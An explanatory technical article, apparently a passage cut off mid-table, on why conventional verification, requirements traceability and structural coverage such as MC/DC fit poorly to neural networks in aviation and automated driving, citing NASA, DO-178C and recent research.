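# Verification and validation of neural networks in safety-critical systems: why conventional testing falls short

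## What do verification and validation ask of safety-critical software?

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that those requirements are right for the intended use. Software is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people, as in an aircraft's flight controls, a car's automatic brakes or an infusion pump. Regulators want evidence of both verification and validation before such a product goes into service. The usual methods of producing that evidence were developed for programs that people write line by line. A neural network gets its behaviour from data, so much of the usual evidence is hard or impossible to produce for it.

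Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) distinguish verification (building the product right) from validation (building the right product) in a NASA report, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*. A product can satisfy one without the other. Suppose an airline wants a warning for crews who have descended too close to the ground, and somebody writes the requirement as "sound the alert at or below 1,000 ft above sea level". The programmer codes exactly that, and every test passes. At an airport 5,000 ft above sea level, an aircraft could then hit the ground without triggering the alert. The software passed verification but failed validation because the crew needed an alert based on height above the ground. No amount of testing against the written requirement would have revealed that.

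### From a hazard to a test

DO-178C, guidance that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the model of conventional practice for airborne software. Work under it starts at the level of the aircraft, with a hazard analysis in which engineers list what can go wrong and how bad each outcome would be. One entry might be "crew descends towards terrain without noticing". To address that hazard, engineers specify an alert in a numbered requirement, say ALT-12: "The system shall sound the altitude alert when height above ground is at or below 1,000 ft." A programmer writes the comparison `height <= 1000` and records that this line implements ALT-12. A tester writes tests from the requirement, not from the code, and records that they cover ALT-12.

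Engineers call these recorded links traceability. A reviewer can follow them forwards from a requirement to find anything that nobody coded or tested, or backwards from a line of code to find functions that nobody asked for. According to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an article in the trade magazine Military Aerospace, developers must connect every function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software meets it. The requirement also serves as the test oracle, the source a tester uses to determine the correct output for a given input. For example, the tester can tell from the requirement that the alert should sound at 640 ft, without consulting anyone.

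Testers can't try every input, so they group them. An equivalence class is a set of inputs that the program should treat in the same way. ALT-12 gives one class from 0 to 1,000 ft (alert) and another from 1,001 ft upwards (silence), if the sensor reports whole feet, and a careful tester adds a class for bad data such as a negative height or a dead sensor. One test from each class then stands for the rest. But tests at 400 ft and 6,000 ft would also pass if the programmer had typed 5,000 for 1,000. Hence boundary value analysis, in which testers try the value at the edge of a class and the values just to either side:

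| What the programmer typed | 999 ft | 1,000 ft | 1,001 ft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `height <= 1000` (correct) | alert | alert | silent |
| `height < 1000` | alert | silent (wrong) | silent |
| `height = 1000` | silent (wrong) | alert | silent |
| `height <= 10000` | alert | alert | alert (wrong) |

Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, work through a similar case, a switch that should trip above 2,500 ft. Tests at 25 ft and 32,000 ft produce both outcomes but show only that the switching point lies somewhere between those altitudes. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 ft locate it to within a foot. They leave how close to the threshold to test to engineering judgement, since it depends on the numerical resolution of the computer and the test equipment.

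Both techniques rely on assumptions that are easy to miss because ordinary software so often satisfies them. The requirement has to state where behaviour changes, or the tester doesn't know where to put the three tests. The program also has to treat all inputs within a class alike, or success at 400 ft is no evidence about 437 ft. Anyone can check that the altitude alert does this by reading the program, which contains a single comparison and nothing that could handle 437 ft differently.

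### How much of the program did the tests reach?

The boundary tests would miss a special case written for 437 ft. Engineers guard against this by measuring structural coverage, the share of a program's internal structure that a set of tests has exercised. A slightly more realistic alert shows how the common measures differ in what they count. Every aircraft passes 1,000 ft before a normal landing, so the alert should sound only if the crew has not prepared the aircraft to land. The code becomes `if A and (B or C) then sound alert`, where A is "height at or below 1,000 ft", B is "landing gear up" and C is "flaps not set for landing".

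Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. A single test with A and B true achieves this here. Decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false, so the tester adds a case with A false. Those two tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the gear and the flaps and written only `if A`.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes that gap. Each condition must take both values, each decision must take both outcomes, and testers must show that each condition can change the outcome independently. In the simplest form of the check they vary one condition and hold the others fixed. Four tests do it:

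| Test | A | B | C | Alert? | What the test adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | true | true | false | yes | starting point |
| 2 | false | true | false | no | differs from test 1 only in A |
| 3 | true | false | false | no | differs from test 1 only in B |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes | differs from test 3 only in C |

Trying every combination would take 2³ = 8 tests. In general, a decision with *n* inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues counted two expressions with 36 or more conditions in the software of five airborne units. Testing every combination of 36 separate inputs would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC might need as few as 37 tests.

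Software can achieve full MC/DC and still contain mistakes. The four tests above never make B and C true together. If a programmer wrote "exclusive or" (one or the other, but not both) instead of "or", the code would pass all four tests and satisfy MC/DC. The alert would stay silent when both the gear is up and the flaps are wrong, which is presumably when the crew needs it most. Hayhurst and colleagues note that only a test with both inputs true can tell the two operators apart.

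So a coverage figure is best read as a check on the tests. When no test runs a line, engineers look for the cause, which may be a missing test, a missing requirement or dead code that no input can reach. They would find the special case for 437 ft this way, because no test of ALT-12 had run that line. Writing a test from the code just to raise the figure defeats the purpose. Whoever writes it tends to take the code's own output as the expected one, and such a test cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented.

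### How much rigour is enough?

Demanding MC/DC of a reading light would waste money. The required effort therefore depends on how bad a failure would be. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts failure conditions into five classes from catastrophic down to no safety effect. Software inherits an assurance level from the worst failure to which it could contribute. Hayhurst and colleagues list the testing that goes with each level under DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the guidance, and DO-178C kept these demands:

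| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements that tests must cover | Structural coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | catastrophic | high-level and low-level | statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | hazardous | high-level and low-level | statement and decision |
| C | major | high-level and low-level | statement |
| D | minor | high-level | none |
| E | none | none | none |

(High-level requirements describe what the software must do. Low-level requirements are detailed enough to code from.)

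The limit for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this from a target for the whole aircraft, whose systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each gets a hundredth of the allowance, 10⁻⁹ per hour. European rules for large aeroplanes set the same limit, according to the training company Sassofia (2024), and call a failure that rare "extremely improbable". A companion summary by Sassofia (2024) explains that such a failure is not expected during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. For example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years logs 90 million hours, so at 10⁻⁹ per hour the expected number of failures is 0.09.

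Nobody measures that rate for the software itself. Hayhurst and colleagues write that statistical quality control works well for physical devices but does not apply to software, and they give this as one reason for the reliance on structural coverage. Level A therefore represents the greatest rigour the industry knows how to require. The belief that this rigour achieves "one in a billion" rests on engineering judgement and a long service record.

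### What a neural network is

Underneath, a neural network is a long piece of arithmetic. Its inputs are numbers, such as sensor readings or the brightness of each pixel in an image. A unit in the network multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The NASA network of 2002 used an S-shaped curve for this. Many later networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

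ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), where *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. Because each ReLU is either off or linear, the output of a network of ReLUs is made up of flat pieces that join at creases.

Two units are enough for the original altitude alert. The network computes the score ReLU(1001 − *h*) − ReLU(1000 − *h*), where *h* is the height in feet. The score is 1 at 999 ft and 1,000 ft, and 0 at 1,001 ft, so the network passes all three boundary tests. A person picked these weights, but normally a training algorithm does that. It starts from random weights, runs the network on labelled examples, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. If the examples include an alert at 940 ft and silence at 1,080 ft, with nothing in between, any switching point in the gap fits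 the data equally well. Training will settle on one of them, and no document will record which. An engineer can at least plot the output against a single input and look, but there is no comparable plot for an input of a million pixels.

Developers divide their labelled examples into three sets. They fit the network's weights on the training set and use a tuning set to make choices such as the size of the network or when to stop training. Machine-learning engineers usually call the tuning set the "validation set", which is unrelated to validation in the safety engineer's sense. Developers use the third set, the held-out test set, only to estimate the error rate. For example, 50 wrong answers on 10,000 test examples suggest an error rate of about 0.5%.

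That estimate applies to inputs like those in the test set. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) explain in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* that machine learning classically assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution and that the system will run under the same conditions. This assumption often fails in real use. Their examples from driving include changed weather, a different camera setup, and a street full of carnival-goers. Such a difference between operating conditions and the data used for training and testing is called distribution shift.

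Engineers try to contain the problem by defining an operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions under which a system is meant to work. For a driver-assistance system, it might read "motorways, daylight, no snow, up to 110 km/h". An operator can then tell when to switch the system off, and a developer can tell what the test set has to represent. But an ODD is much coarser than ALT-12. "Daylight" includes low sun on wet asphalt, and it has no exact boundary at which a tester could place three tests.

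### NASA's early experience

Aerospace engineers faced this more than twenty years ago. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used neural networks to help keep a damaged aircraft controllable, for example one with a stuck rudder or a missing control surface. One network had its weights fixed before flight and gave the flight controller coefficients that describe the aircraft's stability. Another kept learning during flight. Mackall and colleagues concentrated on the fixed network as the easier case, because testers can compute its expected outputs within an acceptable margin.

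They carefully followed the usual train-and-test procedure. Developers train the network on increasingly complex data until the error is as small as possible with as few weights as possible, freeze the weights, and then measure the minimum, maximum and average error on independent test data. But the report warns that a low average error does not show that the network has learned adequately across the whole range of flight conditions. For example, suppose a network is exact at 9,990 of 10,000 test points and off by one unit at the other ten, all in one corner of the flight envelope. The mean squared error is only 0.001, but the network gives a wrong coefficient whenever the aircraft is in that corner.

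Mackall and colleagues also wanted testers to check for unexpected jumps between the data points. This is unnecessary for `height <= 1000`, where the code rules such jumps out, but it is a sensible precaution for a learned curve, because similar inputs may not be treated alike. In their scheme, code verification covers the software that runs the network but not the training, so the code can pass every conventional check while the weights are wrong.

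A year later, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) wrote in *Verification and validation of neural networks* that testing a network on data similar to its training data is adequate in most applications, but insufficient as a basis for certifying complex safety-critical and mission-critical systems. They found that none of the experimental alternatives dominated. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, who worked on the same flight control system, held that neural controllers can be used safely only if they are properly verified and validated. NASA's needs also prompted a book, *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007), which supplements the general IEEE standard for software.

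One experimental approach tried to recover the explicit rules that conventional software has from the start. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004) developed an algorithm that extracts such rules from a flight-control network, to find out whether they could help verify and validate it. A reviewer could read and trace the rules, but somebody would still have to specify what the network should do, because the rules would only describe its actual behavior.

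## Why is it hard to write requirements for a neural network?

NASA's testers could at least calculate what their fixed network should output. Many networks in cars do jobs for which no such calculation exists. The usual example is finding pedestrians in a camera image. People do this at a glance, but nobody has written down how in terms a programmer could code.

### Trying to define "pedestrian"

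A camera outputs a grid of numbers, three for the colour of each pixel. A requirement as exact as ALT-12 would have to state which grids contain a pedestrian, but simple rules based on colour, shape or movement get some cases wrong. "A patch of skin-coloured pixels" misses anyone walking away from the camera in a hooded coat, and it matches sandstone walls. "An upright region at least twice as tall as it is wide" matches lamp posts and misses many wheelchair users. A rule that requires a head above a torso above two legs misses a child about to step out from behind a parked car that hides their legs, and it matches a life-size figure in an advertisement on a bus. Requiring movement as well would exclude the advertisement, but it would also exclude people waiting at the kerb.

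The engineer can revise the requirement after each failure, but each revision adds another word, such as "leg" or "advertisement", that nobody can define in terms of pixels either. Raw pixel values don't help, because almost all of them change when a cloud covers the sun, while the right answer stays the same. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) observe in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that developers turn to machine learning because they cannot specify clear requirements.

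An engineer can still write a reasonable high-level requirement, such as "the system shall detect pedestrians within 50 m", and a person can check it one picture at a time. But there is no low-level requirement that a programmer could code from.

In *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), Borg, Englund and colleagues describe workshops with Swedish automotive experts and conclude that defining verifiable low-level requirements is among the greatest challenges in the area. They also reviewed 64 papers, mostly on machine learning in autonomous systems, and found no proposed solution that dealt with specifying requirements. In their 2017 survey of 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries, 29 said their organisations found verification and validation of machine learning particularly difficult, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. The respondents were volunteers, mostly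 European, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the figures are a rough guide to opinion at the time.

### Examples in place of rules

Developers collect examples to make up for the missing rule. Annotators draw a box around every pedestrian in, say, 100,000 images, and developers train the network to reproduce the boxes. Each labelled image works like a very narrow requirement that gives the answer for exactly one grid of numbers. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the training data as part of the specification, alongside explicit rules such as traffic law, and calls the knowledge in the data implicit. Nobody has stated the answer for any grid outside the collection.

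This leaves the tester without a complete oracle, a way to tell whether any given output is correct. Somebody has to look at each new image, which is slow, and two people may disagree about whether a teenager on a kick scooter counts as a pedestrian. Pullum's article in a systems engineering handbook, *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, reports that when Ishikawa and Yoshioka surveyed engineers on what makes machine learning hard to engineer, the lack of an oracle was among the top answers. Driving decisions may not even have a single right answer. For example, braking gently and changing lanes can both be fine behind a slow lorry.

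Requirements also cannot be traced to individual weights in a network the way ALT-12 can be traced to the line `height <= 1000`. A single weight contributes to the output for a huge number of different images, and no weight implements "children count as pedestrians". Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, note that a network's behaviour depends on both its architecture and the outcome of training, so a reviewer cannot determine that behaviour from the source code. Cheng and colleagues proposed tracing individual neurons to features instead, for example by finding the conditions that activate a given neuron, but they managed this only in part in their case study.

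Developers of a neural network also have trouble telling a bug from a requirement that nobody stated. Suppose a detector misses a man carrying a mattress. Training may have failed to fit examples that the developers supplied, the annotators may have skipped such people, or nobody may have thought of them. With the altitude alert, an engineer can find the cause by comparing the code with the written requirement. If the two disagree, the code is wrong, and if they agree, the requirement is wrong. The detector's developers have no written requirement to use for this comparison. They would probably add pictures of people with mattresses and retrain, whatever the cause, and would never find out whether verification or validation had failed.

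### One dataset, many behaviours

Even perfect labels leave much of a network's behaviour unspecified. Suppose the altitude alert is trained on readings from two instruments, a radar that measures height above the ground (*r*) and a pressure sensor that gives height above sea level (*p*). The network estimates the height as *w*₁*r* + *w*₂*p* and sounds the alert at or below 1,000 ft. If all the training flights approached over the sea, *r* = *p* in every example, and any two weights that add to 1 fit the data perfectly.

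Now the aircraft is 800 ft above the ground near an airport at 5,000 ft, so *r* = 800 and *p* = 5,800:

| Weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) | Error on coastal flights | Estimated height at the mountain airport | Alert? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | none | 800 ft | yes |
| (0.5, 0.5) | none | 3,300 ft | no |
| (0, 1) | none | 5,800 ft | no |

All three networks would score perfectly on a held-out test set of more coastal flights. Which network the developers get depends on the random weights at the start of training.

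Cheng and colleagues met a version of this in a motion predictor for motorway driving. The network has 84 inputs, which describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the condition of the road. It outputs a probability distribution over manoeuvres, expressed as a sideways speed and a forward acceleration. The researchers wanted a guarantee that the mean of this distribution would never be a large leftward speed while another vehicle was on the left. They first checked that the training data contained no such manoeuvre. Then they trained several networks on the same data and used formal verification to find the largest leftward speed that each could output with a vehicle alongside:

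| Network (presumably layers × units per layer) | Maximum leftward speed with a vehicle on the left |
| --- | --- |
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s |
| 4 × 60 | not found in the time allowed, but never above 3 m/s |

To the researchers' surprise, not all the networks could guarantee the safety property. They state no pass mark, so a reader can't tell which ones failed, but the differences are large enough to matter. Two cars 1.8 m wide in the middle of 3.5 m lanes have 1.7 m between them. At 0.47 m/s that gap closes in 3.6 seconds, and at 2.11 m/s in 0.8 seconds. (These are worst cases, and some of the inputs behind them may never occur on a road.)

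Leaving dangerous manoeuvres out of the training data did not prevent the network from producing them. An example can show a good lane change, but it cannot specify that a manoeuvre must never happen. Training does not directly constrain the network's output in situations that are absent from the data.

Cheng's networks differed in size, so some of the variation may come from their design. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compared networks with the same design. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. To look for this, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training.

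The 50 copies averaged 75.9% correct on ordinary held-out images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so by the usual standard they were interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones, so developers could not have used the normal test results to pick the copies that handled pixelation better.

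Distribution shift explains the drop in the average, but not the spread among the copies. If all the copies had simply learned the same wrong pattern from the training data, they should have failed to about the same degree. Larger models trained on more data still had the problem. Their spread shrank to 0.8 points on pixelated images, but it was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50. D'Amour and colleagues also found that ten copies of a medical model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

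### What newer driving models add

Those experiments are several years old, and much recent driving research instead uses end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns sensor data into a planned path. Developers of these systems no longer need a separate pedestrian detector with outputs that an annotator can check. The training examples are recordings of human driving, so the implicit specification is something like "drive as these people drove".

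Matching recorded human driving is a weak specification. *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes models that were trained on real recordings and then drove through the same scenes in a simulator. They did poorly, tending either to keep accelerating until they hit another vehicle or to slow to a stop. This is probably because the recordings cover only the positions that competent drivers got into. Once the network drifts a metre off the recorded line, it has few examples to go by, and its next decision takes it further off. Adding synthetic data helped. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five models and found that ranking them by closeness to the recorded path did not always give the same order as ranking them by how well they drove in simulation.

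It is also unclear whether such models learn to drive or learn particular roads. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) retrained driving models after separating the training and test drives by location. One of them, DiffusionDrive, scored about 6 points higher with the original split than with the geographic one. The gap was 6.9 points at test locations that a training drive had covered and 0.7 points elsewhere, which is within the margin of error. The overall score was higher with the original split for every combination of random seeds tried.

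The evidence on seeds is mixed. *PRISM* (2026) criticises the habit of reporting end-to-end results from a single training run and finds significant variance between runs, especially in collision rates, though its learning curves rest on only two runs each. In *CLOVER* (2026), by contrast, three retrainings of the planner differed by less than 0.02 points on a standard benchmark. The two results may be compatible, since D'Amour's 50 classifiers also agreed closely on ordinary test images and differed only on unusual ones. A stable benchmark score therefore doesn't show that retrained planners would behave alike in a situation the benchmark lacks.

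Results with robots are similarly uneven. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), researchers trained several kinds of network to control a cheap robot arm. One kind was SmolVLA, a model that turns images and a written instruction into movements. After 100 demonstrations, one SmolVLA seed succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, while another failed every trial and did so again when retested. After 200 demonstrations, the second seed did better than the first, but it scored 7 out of 10 on one day and 2 out of 10 six days later, so ten trials are too few to say much about any one network. For the other kinds of network, the differences between seeds were no larger than chance could explain.

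Averages can also hide disagreement between models about individual cases. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures how often at least one model in a set of similarly accurate models gives a conflicting answer. In some settings, this happened for about half of all cases. For a person in front of the car, the answer from whichever network the manufacturer installed matters more than the average.

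Researchers have started to look for such differences deliberately. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, built a planner that takes a list of objects instead of images, so that they could move, add or remove a car and watch the planned path change. The planner achieved top scores on several simulated driving benchmarks, but these changes exposed biases and shortcuts in it, so they called for richer and less biased data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies the smallest extra test that can separate two models with equal scores. In the altimeter example, that test would be one approach to a mountain airport, and someone would still have to know which of the two answers is right.

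### What engineers can still write down

When engineers cannot specify the function a neural network should compute, they can specify the data instead. They start from the operational design domain (ODD) and list what the examples must cover, for instance "at least 200 pedestrians in rain at night, between 10 and 50 m away". *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires a well-defined and validated ODD for this, since developers have to sample their data from it. For urban driving, *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes deriving the ODD from the scenarios the vehicle must handle, checking which ODD conditions existing datasets lack, and planning new recordings to fill the gaps. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) requires simulated data for a lidar detector, which senses objects by laser, to reproduce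 factors including scan frequency, sensor noise, fog and rain.

A reviewer can verify requirements of this kind by counting pictures, but the number available for each combination of conditions shrinks quickly as conditions are added. With 5 times of day, 4 kinds of weather, 6 road types and 5 kinds of pedestrian, there are 600 combinations, so 10,000 pictures provide an average of fewer than 17 for each. Even if a dataset meets every quota, the network may not learn the right thing from it, as the coastal flights showed. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead derives a readable ODD from the conditions in which a trained detector already works reliably. This ODD is useful for deciding when to switch the detector off, but using it as a specification is circular, because a detector that fails at dusk gets an ODD that excludes dusk.

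Metamorphic testing lets a tester check a program without knowing the correct output. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks how the output changes. For example, a tester who doesn't know the value of sin(1.2) can still check that the program returns the same value for sin(π − 1.2). One relation for driving, from *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), is that a vehicle should slow down if the same drive takes place at night. The tester runs the scenario twice and compares the speeds, without having to decide what the correct speed is. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language-model agents to automate metamorphic testing for driving, and *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) applies it to robots that follow written instructions.

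The relations are themselves requirements, and they can be wrong. Another relation in the same set requires a vehicle avoiding an obstacle to keep its steering unchanged when more road users appear. If one of them is a cyclist in the escape path, keeping the steering unchanged would be dangerous. A network can also satisfy relations while being consistently wrong. For example, a detector that never finds anybody satisfies every relation of the form "this change should not affect the answer".

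Even a sensible relation needs limits. Frost on the lens shouldn't change whether the system detects a car, but with enough frost nobody could see one. Hu and colleagues used human eyesight to set the limit. They showed images to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. Some images were originals and others had one of eight alterations, such as frost, blur or noise. The researchers scored the visual change from 0 (no visible loss of quality) towards 1 (almost nothing of the original left) and looked for the score at which people's performance dropped. For frost, people's accuracy held up to 0.84, and their answers stayed the same as for the original image up to 0.91. The network's accuracy must therefore not fall for frost up to 0.84, and its answers must stay as consistent up to 0.91 as they are for the slightest changes.

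This requirement is numerical, and a program can test it. ResNet50, a well-known classifier, did not pass for image noise. Its estimated loss of accuracy was only 0.45 percentage points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a real loss with 95% confidence. The thresholds apply only to the task and the kind of image that people saw. On a second set of much smaller pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The accuracy requirement is also relative, so a network that recognises a third of the cars in clear images and a third in altered ones satisfies it.

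Finally, engineers can state explicit safety properties over a few variables. Cheng and colleagues specified "no large leftward speed while a vehicle is on the left", which they could do because their network's inputs describe neighbouring vehicles using numbers with known meanings. When the inputs are pixels, "a vehicle is on the left" is as hard to define as "pedestrian". *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that formal verification of such large driving networks is much less developed than benchmark testing.

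*UniSTPA* (2025) therefore places requirements around the network. It derives them from a hazard analysis of an end-to-end driving system and adds separate monitors for the car's motion, perception and planned path. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) extends hazard analysis to cars that take instructions in ordinary language, where a passenger's request can itself create a hazard. Properties like these rule out some bad behaviour but describe little of what a car should do, so a car that stays parked would satisfy Cheng's property.

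### Aren't ordinary requirements incomplete too?

Requirements for conventional systems are also hard to write. The ground-proximity warning tied to sea level failed because of its requirement, and it involved no neural network. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says that nobody can list every driving situation, and that covering the essential ones is just as ambitious for conventional testing. On this view, neural networks have the same problem engineers have faced for decades, but to a greater degree.

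Requirements for conventional software are also incomplete, but a programmer has to decide what the code does in the cases they leave out. If ALT-12 doesn't cover a dead height sensor, the programmer's decision ends up in a line of code that a reviewer can read and question. In a neural network, training determines the behavior for every unstated case at once, partly by chance, without producing a line that a reviewer could check.

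In conventional software, engineers who notice the gap can add a requirement about dead sensors, change a few lines and use the links between requirements and code to work out which tests to rerun. Retraining a network to recognise people with mattresses can change all of its weights, including those it relies on for people without mattresses. Engineers then can't rely on the old test results, because they came from a network with different weights. These objections are much weaker for a network that replaces a table of known answers, because the table gives engineers a complete specification, whereas for pedestrians they have only examples and a few partial rules.

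## Does structural coverage mean anything for a neural network?

Engineers who can't write complete requirements for a network can still ask how much of it their tests exercised. Structural coverage measures this for conventional software. Its strictest common form is MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition can independently change the outcome. Cheng and colleagues argue that MC/DC is either trivial or almost intractable for a neural network, depending on each unit's activation function. Checking this claim requires a definition of "covering" a network, and there are at least three candidates.

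### Covering the code, the units or the patterns

The program that runs a network of ReLUs is short:

```
for each layer
    for each unit in the layer
        z = weighted sum of the inputs + constant
        if z > 0 then output z else output 0
```

A single input executes every line of the code. It will almost always turn some units on (*z* above zero) and others off, so the `if` evaluates both true and false. Because the decision contains only one condition, this one test achieves full MC/DC of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, writing from inside the aviation industry, make the same point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They note that a single test case can give 100% coverage because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would probably leave the coverage figure unchanged.

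An engineer might object that the loop hides many separate decisions, and write out each unit of a 300-unit network as its own `if`. MC/DC then requires each unit to be on at least once and off at least once. That takes at most 600 tests, and usually far fewer, because each input sets all 300 units at the same time. If every unit were on for a random half of all inputs, ten inputs would leave fewer than one unit, on average, stuck in a single state. (Real networks can contain units that hardly ever switch, or never do.)

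A much stricter criterion requires tests to produce every on/off pattern across the whole network. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶. Some patterns are impossible, but somebody would have to work out which ones. In the altitude alert ReLU(1001 − *h*) − ReLU(1000 − *h*), for example, no height turns the second unit on while the first is off. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, compare this criterion to testing every path through a program and describe full coverage as NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method.

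Cheng's claim that MC/DC is "trivial" applies to units that use the arctangent. They say one test covers the code, which is right because the function is a smooth curve with no `if` in it. They call MC/DC intractable for ReLUs because the branching possibilities grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The number of activation patterns does grow that way, but MC/DC doesn't require testing every combination, even in conventional code.

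So MC/DC is easy to satisfy for ReLUs too, and path coverage is the intractable criterion. But satisfying MC/DC isn't useful evidence about the network, because code coverage depends on how somebody wrote the arithmetic, while the learned behaviour is in the weights. A programmer can even remove the last branch by writing `max(0, z)`, without changing what the network does.

### Measures designed for networks

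Researchers have tried to find a measure between these extremes. Pei and colleagues proposed the first, neuron coverage, in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore. (A neuron is a unit by another name.) For a set of tests and a threshold *t*,

neuron coverage = (units whose output exceeds *t* in at least one test) ÷ (all units)

The tool DeepGauge followed in 2018 with finer versions. Most of them start by recording the lowest and highest output of each unit on the training data:

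| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| *k*-multisection coverage | split each unit's training range into *k* equal sections; sections reached ÷ (*k* × units) |
| boundary coverage | (units pushed above their range + units pushed below it) ÷ (2 × units) |
| strong activation coverage | units pushed above their range ÷ units |
| top-*k* coverage | units that were among the *k* most active in their layer at least once ÷ units |

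All of these look at one unit at a time, whereas MC/DC is about the effect of a condition on a decision. Sun and colleagues therefore treat each unit as a decision and the units in the layer before it as its conditions. In their sign-sign coverage, two tests cover a pair of units in neighbouring layers if

- the earlier unit switches between on and off,
- no other unit in its layer switches, and
- the later unit switches.

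Coverage is the number of covered pairs divided by the total number of pairs. Three layers of 100 units contain 20,000 neighbouring pairs, which take a lot of testing but are far fewer than 10⁹⁰. Sun and colleagues also define three variants that accept a large enough change in value in place of a switch. The developer sets the threshold for that change.

A network of three units shows how this works. Let A = ReLU(*x*), B = ReLU(*y*) and C = ReLU(5 + A − 2B).

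| Test | *x* | *y* | A | B | Sum reaching C | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (on) | 1 (on) | 4 | on |
| 2 | −1 | 6 | 0 (off) | 6 (on) | −7 | off |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 (off) | 0 (off) | 5 | on |

Test 1 alone gives 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of zero. Sign-sign coverage requires all three tests. Between tests 1 and 2, A and C switch while B stays on, which covers the pair A–C. Tests 2 and 3 cover B–C in the same way.

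The tests don't justify the coverage credit for A–C, though. C switched off in test 2 because B rose from 1 to 6. If *y* stays at 1 and only A switches off, the sum is 3 and C stays on. In ordinary MC/DC the tester can hold the other conditions fixed, since "true" is a single value. But a unit counts as "on" at any positive value, so B can stay on while its effect on C changes. The worked example in Sun's paper has the same flaw. The sum reaching the later unit falls by 14.8, from 0.8 to −14, and the unit that gets the credit accounts for only 0.8 of that.

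Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, ignores structure and asks how unusual an input looks from inside the network. The tester records the outputs of one layer, α(*x*), and compares them with those for the training data. One version estimates how densely the training examples of the predicted class lie around α(*x*) and takes −log(density), so that sparse surroundings give a high score. The other is a ratio of distances:

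surprise = distance from α(*x*) to its nearest training example *a* of the predicted class ÷ distance from *a* to its nearest training example of any other class

If an input is 4 units from *a*, and *a* is 2 units from another class, the input scores 2. Surprise coverage divides the range of scores into sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach.

The choice of measure matters enormously. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, applied several measures to the standard test sets of well-known networks. TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway:

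| Coverage (%) | LeNet-1 (handwritten digits) | ResNet20 (small photographs) | TinyTaxiNet (runway images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0 | 100 | 100 | 67.65 |
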